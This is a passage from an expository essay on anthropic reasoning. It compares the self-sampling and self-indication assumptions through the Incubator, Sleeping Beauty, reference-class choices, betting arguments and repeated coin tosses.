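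Accepting it brings considerable gains. Adam's descendants will know whether the deer came, so their moments can go into a different class from his, and his credence in the deer stays at one in ten thousand. The Doomsday argument also loses its force if later people's moments are outside our class. And the first human in *Alternatives to the Self-Indication Assumption Are Doomed* need not expect twenty coins to land heads, because he no longer has to update using the conditional credences he had before learning he was first.

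### How small the class can be

The simplest way to draw such narrow classes is to include only the observer-moments that you can't tell apart from your own. Bostrom calls this the minimal reference class. In the Incubator it gives the same answers as Model 4, even if the men have distinguishing sensations, such as a pain in the toe, as long as you count the worlds with and without the pain separately. Bostrom rejects the minimal reference class, although it is neat and has no arbitrary boundaries.

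The formula prior × n / r shows the problem with the minimal class. Everyone in that class shares your evidence, so r equals n and the weight is just the prior. An observation therefore can't favour one hypothesis over another if somebody makes it under both.

In a very large universe, somebody nearly always makes a given observation, whichever theory is true. Bostrom (2002), in *Self-Locating Belief in Big Worlds*, compares the theory that the cosmic background radiation has a temperature of 2.7 kelvin, as astronomers have measured, with the theory that it is 3.1 kelvin. Black holes emit particles at random, and there is a minute probability that one of them will emit a brain with the experience of reading 2.7 on an instrument. With enough black holes, such freak observers exist even if the true figure is 3.1. On the minimal class, the astronomers' measurements therefore don't favour 2.7.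 With a wider class they favour it overwhelmingly, because nearly everyone who measures the temperature gets 2.7 if that is the true figure, and hardly anyone does if the true figure is 3.1.

Bostrom simplifies the problem to three rooms in Blackbeards and Whitebeards. God tosses a fair coin and creates either two black-bearded men and one white-bearded man, or one black-bearded man and two white-bearded men. You see that your beard is black. If the reference class includes all three men, SSA gives a credence of 2/3 that two of them have black beards, as does SIA. If SSA uses the minimal reference class, which includes only men who see that their own beard is black, it gives 1/2.

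Carlsmith's case of ten people, either one or all of whom have red jackets, is a harsher test of the same kind. With all ten in the class, SSA and SIA both gave a person in red a credence of 10/11 that everyone is in red. The minimal class seems to leave that credence at 1/2. A forum comment, *Is God's coin toss with equal numbers a counterexample to mrcSSA?*, at first disputes this. The commenter argues that before you see your jacket, you can't tell yourself apart from any of the ten people in the rooms. The probability that your jacket is red is therefore 1/10 if one person has a red jacket and 1 if everyone does, and ordinary updating yields 10/11. In an added note, the commenter concedes that a believer in the minimal class describes the evidence differently, as "someone has a red jacket", which was certain in either case.

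The minimal class gives 10/11 if you fix it in the dark and then update, and 1/2 if you redefine it once the light is on. A defender of the minimal class can't choose whichever method is convenient, because fixing the class in the dark gives 1/3 in the Incubator, the answer Bostrom wanted to avoid.

Carlsmith uses this to object to Model 4. To keep his credence at 1/2 in the Incubator, Bostrom puts the men who know they have black beards in a separate reference class. If he did the same for people who know they have red jackets, his credence would stay at 1/2 there too, and he would fail to learn from the jacket. If he uses the wide class for the jackets and the narrow one for the beards, he seems to be choosing the class to get the answer he wants.

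As the start of a principled reply, Bostrom suggests that observer-moments might belong in the same class if they are applying the same rule of reasoning to the same uncertainty. In Blackbeards and Whitebeards, no man can deduce how the coin fell, so all three belong together. In the Incubator, the white-bearded man can deduce it, so he has no use for the rule and falls outside the class. The suggestion also suits cosmology, where astronomers who measure 2.7 and those who measure 3.1 are all still uncertain which theory is true. Bostrom doesn't rely on it because it is hard to say when two people are following the same rule.

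It would not help with the red jackets anyway. Anyone in a blue jacket can deduce that only one person has a red one, just as the white-bearded man can deduce the large outcome. The same criterion therefore excludes the people in blue from the class, and the credence of a person in red returns to 1/2. Bostrom can reject this result only by finding another difference between the blue jackets and the white beard, most obviously that the number of people is fixed in the jacket case but not in the beard case.

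Bostrom expects the choice of reference class to remain partly subjective, within the limits set by cases like these. He compares it to the choice of a prior, on which reasonable people can also differ. Carlsmith finds the comparison helpful up to a point, but a prior at least represents how probable you think a world is before you consider the evidence, and he has seen no comparable account of what a reference class represents.

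## Sleeping Beauty, bets and repeated tosses

The Incubator closely resembles Sleeping Beauty, a puzzle that Adam Elga brought to philosophers' attention in 2000. Experimenters put Beauty to sleep on Sunday and toss a fair coin. They wake her on Monday whichever way it falls, then put her back to sleep. If the coin fell heads, she sleeps through the rest of the experiment. If it fell tails, they erase her memory of Monday and wake her again on Tuesday. Beauty knows all this, but when she wakes she can't tell which day it is. What should her credence in heads be then, and what should it become if somebody tells her it is Monday?

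Sleeping Beauty becomes the Incubator when men in rooms replace awakenings. Heads corresponds to the small outcome. Hearing that it is Monday corresponds to seeing a black beard, because there is a Monday awakening and a black-bearded man however the coin falls. The three main answers to Beauty's questions match three of the answers to the Incubator. The credences below are in heads, the small outcome, while those in the earlier tables of models are in the large one.

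| | On waking (in the dark) | Told it is Monday (seeing a black beard) | Matching answer to the Incubator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thirder | 1/3 | 1/2 | SIA |
| Lewis's halfer | 1/2 | 2/3 | SSA |
| Double halfer | 1/2 | 1/2 | Model 4 |

### Elga's argument and Lewis's reply

Elga is a thirder. If the coin fell tails, the Monday and Tuesday awakenings feel the same, so Beauty should think them equally probable. The experimenters don't need the result until Monday night, so they could toss the coin then. If Beauty knows it is Monday, her credence that a fair coin will fall heads should therefore be 1/2. So heads-and-Monday is as probable as tails-and-Monday, which is as probable as tails-and-Tuesday. These are the only possibilities, so each has probability 1/3.

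David Lewis replied in 2001 that Beauty's credence in heads should stay at 1/2, as it was on Sunday. She already knew then that she would wake at least once, so waking teaches her nothing about the coin. Lewis accepts Elga's first step, so he splits the other half, her credence in tails, equally between Monday and Tuesday. If Beauty then hears that it is Monday, she rules out one of these quarters, and her credence in heads rises to (1/2) / (1/2 + 1/4) = 2/3. She must have this credence even if the coin has not yet been tossed and she will toss it herself. According to *Inference by Multiple Identical Observers* (Barlow, 2025), nearly everyone who has written about the puzzle since has found this unsatisfactory.

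SSA has the same consequence for people. *Self-locating Priors and Cosmological Measures* (Dorr and Arntzenius 2016) takes from Bostrom a version of the Incubator in which the machine makes one person in cell 1 before tossing the coin that decides whether it fills another 99 cells. If this person learned his cell number before the toss, his credence under SSA that the fair coin was about to land the way that fills the other cells would be 1/101. The case is analogous to Lazy Adam, with the coin toss in place of the deer.

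Barlow reduces the dispute to two unknowns. Let a be Beauty's credence in heads-and-Monday and b her credence in tails-and-Monday. Elga's first step gives tails-and-Tuesday credence b as well, so a + 2b = 1. His second step requires a = b. Lewis requires a = 1/2. Any two of these equations determine a and b and contradict the third. Elga's two give a = b = 1/3, while his first and Lewis's give a = 1/2 and b = 1/4. A double halfer wants a = b and a = 1/2. The two Monday credences then add up to 1, so on waking Beauty must be certain that it is Monday. At least one philosopher accepts this. Most double halfers instead change the rule for learning what day it is, as Bostrom does in Model 4. Barlow proves that general versions of the three requirements are compatible only if every result that produces observers produces the same number of them, which is why the two rules give the same answer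 in Dungeon.

He supports Elga's second step with an example in which an outsider telephones the black-bearded man's room. Somebody would answer whichever way the coin fell, so the caller's credence in the large outcome stays at 1/2. The man who answers knows the same things about the coin as the caller, yet under SSA his credence is 1/3. Bostrom can reply, as he did about Adam, that an outsider and a member of the reference class may reasonably disagree.

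That reply is harder to give in a case by Pittard, which Barlow also discusses. Experimenters choose one of four women at random and wake her three times in a night, each time with a different one of the others. All four forget each awakening. When two of the women wake together, one of them must be the chosen woman, and each has the same reason to think she is. But a halfer who counts only her own awakenings has a credence of 1/4 that she was chosen and 3/4 that the other woman was. The other woman's credences are the reverse, and neither changes hers after they discuss it. Pittard accepts this and remains a halfer. SSA can avoid the disagreement if all four women belong to one reference class, because the night then contains six awakenings whoever was chosen, and each woman's credence that she was chosen is 1/2.

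### Where the two puzzles differ

Lewis argues that waking leaves Beauty's Sunday credence unchanged, but the men in the Incubator had no earlier credence that their existence could leave unchanged. For them, the case for 1/2 in the dark rests on the coin's known chance, and SSA and SIA differ over whether a man's existence counts as further evidence. You could therefore accept Lewis's argument about Beauty and still use SIA in the Incubator. Elga's argument transfers more easily, since it uses only possibilities open after waking.

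The puzzles also differ in that Beauty is one person while the men are several. Neal (2006), in *Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning*, argues that this makes no difference, using a story without memory loss. A sailor visits a woman in each of two ports, and both want a child by him. He tosses a coin to decide whether to have one child or two. If he has one, the mother will be the woman whose city comes first in a guidebook he hasn't read. You are his child, and you know all this except which city comes first. Your mother was certain to have a child if he had two, and had an even chance if he had one. Your credence that you are an only child should therefore be 1/3, rising to 1/2 if you learn that your city comes first, as thirders hold in Beauty's case.

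The arithmetic is right, but the argument depends largely on your mother. She was there before the toss and might have remained childless, so your birth gives her ordinary evidence about the toss, and you can reason as she does. This makes the story resemble Olum's random protocol. Nobody in the Incubator could have been passed over, so a believer in SSA can agree with Neal about the sailor without changing his answer about the men.

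Some philosophers judge the two puzzles differently. In *Four Problems about Self-Locating Belief*, Bradley (2012) is a halfer about Beauty, because she was certain to observe a day on which she was awake. He also accepts that, in a world with either one or two people in numbered cubicles, learning you are person 1 supports the smaller number, as SSA implies. Christopher Meacham had proposed a rule on which Beauty's credence stays at 1/2 even after she hears that it is Monday. Bradley finds this rule far less plausible for the people in cubicles than for Beauty, and suspects it is ad hoc. If he is right, Model 4 loses some of the support it might have drawn from double halfers.

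Cian Dorr defended Elga's 1/3 in 2002, but with Arntzenius he gives SSA's answers to the hundred-cell Incubator. A principle that Dorr and Arntzenius propose makes the two positions compatible. It sets your prior credence that you have some property equal to the expected share of all observers' time that people with that property take up. In a world full of other people, Beauty's awakenings take up about twice as large a share if the coin fell tails, so the principle gives her a credence of about 1/3 in heads. The Incubator's world has no one outside the rooms, so its inhabitants take up all of observers' time whichever way the coin falls.

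### Bostrom on Beauty, and the effect of outsiders

Bostrom makes this the centre of his own treatment, in the last chapter of *Anthropic Bias*, *Observation Selection Theory Applied*. He thinks the puzzle has no single answer until we specify who else exists and which observer-moments Beauty counts in her reference class. If she counts only moments just after waking, her credence in heads is 1/2. Now suppose that she is the only observer there ever is, and that she counts all her moments, including those when she knows what day it is. Bostrom gives her three moments if the coin fell heads, one of them just after waking, and four if it fell tails, two of them just after waking. Her credence in heads is then

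(1/2 × 1/3) / (1/2 × 1/3 + 1/2 × 2/4) = 2/5.

If she also counts a large number of outsiders, who exist whichever way the coin falls, her credence approaches 1/3.

The same thing happens in the Incubator. If N outsiders belong to the reference class, SSA's credence in the dark that the outcome is large is (2N + 2) / (3N + 4). This is 1/2 with no outsiders, about 0.65 with ten, and close to SIA's 2/3 with a thousand. After a man sees his black beard, that credence is (N + 1) / (2N + 3), which rises from 1/3 towards 1/2 as N grows. The disagreement between the two rules therefore depends on the stipulation that the world is otherwise empty.

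Bostrom presents this as a way to accommodate both intuitions about Beauty. It also makes her credence about a coin in one laboratory depend on how many strangers she counts in her reference class. Neal objects that choosing a reference class expresses an ethical judgement, if anything, and shouldn't affect beliefs about matters of fact.

### Conditioning on everything you remember

Neal's own method, Full Non-indexical Conditioning, has no reference class. You condition on the fact that somebody has exactly your memories and perceptions, however trivial, but not on the fact that this somebody is you. When Beauty wakes, she may notice a fly crawling up the wall. Let ε be the tiny probability that any given awakening matches hers in every such detail. The probability that such an awakening occurs is ε if the coin fell heads and almost 2ε if it fell tails, because on tails she wakes twice.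 Her credence in heads is therefore 1/3. By the same reasoning, a man in the dark assigns probability 2/3 to the large outcome. Once he sees that his beard is black, he lowers this to 1/2, because each outcome contains only one black-bearded man who might match his memories.

These answers match SIA's, but they depend on details that seem unrelated to the coin. If the two awakenings were exactly alike, the second would add no new chance of a match, and the method would give 1/2. Neal replies that exact duplication is arguably impossible in principle.

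The problem is harder to set aside in cosmology, because in a vast universe somebody has your evidence whichever theory is true. This difficulty made Bostrom reject the minimal reference class, and Neal's method faces it too. Neal proposes ignoring universes that large, which Dorr and Arntzenius call patently unreasonable.

Bradley objects to a similar argument by Mike Titelbaum, in which Beauty sees a coloured paper at each awakening. If she wakes twice, she sees red once and blue once, in an unknown order, and if she wakes once, the colour is random. Suppose she sees red. "Beauty sees red on some day" was certain on tails and had a probability of 1/2 on heads, so her credence in heads falls to 1/3. Bradley points out that by this reasoning every measurement supports the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, on which every result occurs in some branch, so even ancient observations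 of the weather would have confirmed it.

### Bets

Betting arguments work well in Dungeon. Suppose each of the hundred prisoners pays x for a ticket that pays 1 if his cell is blue. Ninety tickets pay out, so the prisoners together gain 90 − 100x, and the average gain is 0.9 − x. Both are zero when x is 0.9, so the fair price is 0.9 whether you add up the gains or average them. This equals the credence that both SSA and SIA recommend.

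In the Incubator, the number of bettors depends on the coin. Suppose every man in the dark pays x for a ticket that pays 1 if the outcome is large. If you add up everyone's winnings, the expected gain is

1/2 × 2(1 − x) − 1/2 × x = 1 − 3x/2,

so the fair price is 2/3. If each world counts once, because you average the winnings of the people in it, the expected gain is

1/2 × (1 − x) − 1/2 × x = 1/2 − x,

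and the fair price is 1/2.

After the lights come on, suppose that only men with black beards can buy. There is now one buyer on either result, and the total gain gives a fair price of 1/2. If you average over everybody in the rooms, the black-bearded man's gain in the large outcome counts for half, because he shares that world with a man who didn't bet. The expected gain is then 1/2 × (1 − x)/2 − 1/2 × x, which is zero at 1/3. If you average over the buyers alone, the price is 1/2. Each way of counting reproduces one of the answers to the Incubator:

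| Whose gains count | Fair price in the dark | Fair price after seeing a black beard | Same as |
|---|---|---|---|
| The total of everyone's gains | 2/3 | 1/2 | SIA |
| The average over everyone in the rooms | 1/2 | 1/3 | SSA |
| The average over those now able to buy | 1/2 | 1/2 | Model 4 |

The man who follows the last row stops including the white-bearded man in the average as soon as the light comes on. Because he makes this change, someone can make money from him by trading tickets with him before and after the light comes on.

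Thirders usually add up the gains from all the awakenings. In Neal's example, Beauty can accept a bet at each awakening that wins her two dollars on tails and loses her three on heads. With a credence of 1/2 she would refuse it. But on tails she wins four dollars over two awakenings, so accepting gains her fifty cents per experiment on average, and she can already see on Sunday that she will want to accept. *Can rational choice guide us to correct de se beliefs?* (2017) generalises the point. When the payoffs of separate bets add up, a thirder who uses causal decision theory, which counts only what a choice brings about, always maximises her total expected payoff, but a halfer sometimes doesn't. Some halfers reply by adopting evidential decision theory, which also counts what a choice is a sign of. *A Dutch Book against Sleeping Beauties Who Are Evidential Decision Theorists* (2017) gives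 a set of bets on which a Beauty who uses this theory is sure to lose.

The reply does show that Beauty's bets are weaker evidence of her credence than they seem. Suppose her credence in tails is 1/2, but she treats her choice as evidence of what she does at the other awakening. She then counts the gain on tails twice, and will pay up to 2/3 for a ticket that pays 1 on tails. A causal thirder will also pay up to 2/3, because she counts the gain once but thinks tails is twice as probable as heads. An evidential thirder counts the gain twice and also thinks tails is twice as probable, so she will pay up to 4/5.

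### Decisions without credences

Armstrong concludes that we should stop looking for the right credence and ask directly what to do. His anthropic decision theory uses only the coin's known chance, the agents' goals and the fact that identical agents will choose alike. On Sunday, a Beauty who wants to raise as much money as possible for some cause would want her later selves to buy tickets on tails at any price below 2/3, so she commits to this. The people created in the Incubator have no earlier self to make such a commitment, so Armstrong imagines that Beauty also forgets everything before Monday except her goals and the set-up. She would have no reason to pay to get the lost memories back, because they wouldn't affect her decision. A created person in the same situation should therefore choose as she does.

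Agents who care about everyone's total welfare also pay up to 2/3, while those who care about the average welfare of the created people pay up to 1/2. If they include Ω outsiders in the average, they pay up to (2Ω + 2) / (3Ω + 4), which equals the credence that SSA gives when the reference class contains the same number of outsiders. The seemingly arbitrary choice of which people you might have been can therefore be replaced by a choice of which people you care about.

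Selfishness is ambiguous. Suppose the two possible people are Beauty and Snow White, and the small outcome creates either of them with equal probability. If Beauty cares only about her own body, she ignores the loss in a world containing only Snow White. Her expected gain is −x/4 + (1 − x)/2, so she pays up to 2/3. If she regards whoever exists in the small outcome as herself, because their minds are identical, she counts the loss there in full and pays only up to 1/2.

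Armstrong takes all this as evidence that probability is the wrong tool here. The calculations support a weaker conclusion, that we can't use bets to determine which credence is right until we know whose gains matter. A believer in SIA can think the large outcome twice as probable and still pay only 1/2, if he gives each person's gain half as much weight in a world with two people. And someone in the dark may want to know how the coin landed even if he has nothing to decide.

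### Many tosses

Suppose God tosses the coin many times and creates a separate batch of people each time. About half the batches will be large, and these will contain about two thirds of the people. If everyone belongs to one reference class, SSA's credence that your own batch is large therefore approaches SIA's:

| Number of tosses | SSA, dark | SSA, light |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| 2 | 0.58 | 0.41 |
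| 10 | 0.65 | 0.48 |
| Without limit | 0.67 | 0.50 |

A believer in SSA can refuse to reason from a series of tosses that never took place, so the repeated case doesn't prove that SIA is right about a single toss. Bostrom, in *Observation Selection Theory Applied*, says that Beauty's credence should be close to 1/3 if there really is a long series of experiments, but allows 1/2 if there is only one. Barlow notes that if Beauty repeats the experiment every week, the coin falls heads in half the weeks, but only a third of her awakenings are in those weeks. These frequencies don't settle what her credence should be, because we still have to decide whether it should match the weeks or the awakenings.

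One objection to the refusal is that it makes your credence about this coin depend on whether God has tossed others, however far away. Olum makes this objection to the Doomsday argument. Bostrom holds that the argument fails if there are many extraterrestrial civilisations, some short-lived and some long-lived, since we should then expect to be in one of the long-lived ones. Olum finds it very strange that our prospects should depend on places we can never communicate with. SSA's defenders can reply that the distant civilisations affect only our evidence about our future, not the future itself, but the dependence is still hard to accept.

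The choice of rule hardly matters for some questions in cosmology. Barlow models a multiverse in which each universe has its own value of the cosmological constant, which affects how many observers the universe contains. If there are many universes, the halfer's and the thirder's rules both make the probability that an observer will find a given value proportional to the number of observers expected at that value. If there is probably only one universe, the halfer's probabilities hardly depend on these numbers.

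Halfers and thirders can still disagree in a large universe. Barlow also describes a universe with two large zones. The density of observers in the first is known, and a single coin toss makes the second either equally crowded or a hundred times more crowded. A halfer starts at even odds, but on learning that he lives in the first zone he becomes 98% confident that the second is only as crowded as the first, although he has observed nothing there. A thirder who learns the same thing ends at even odds. They disagree however many observers there are, because one toss sets the density throughout the second zone, just as a single theory sets the number of observers everywhere in the presumptuous philosopher's universe.
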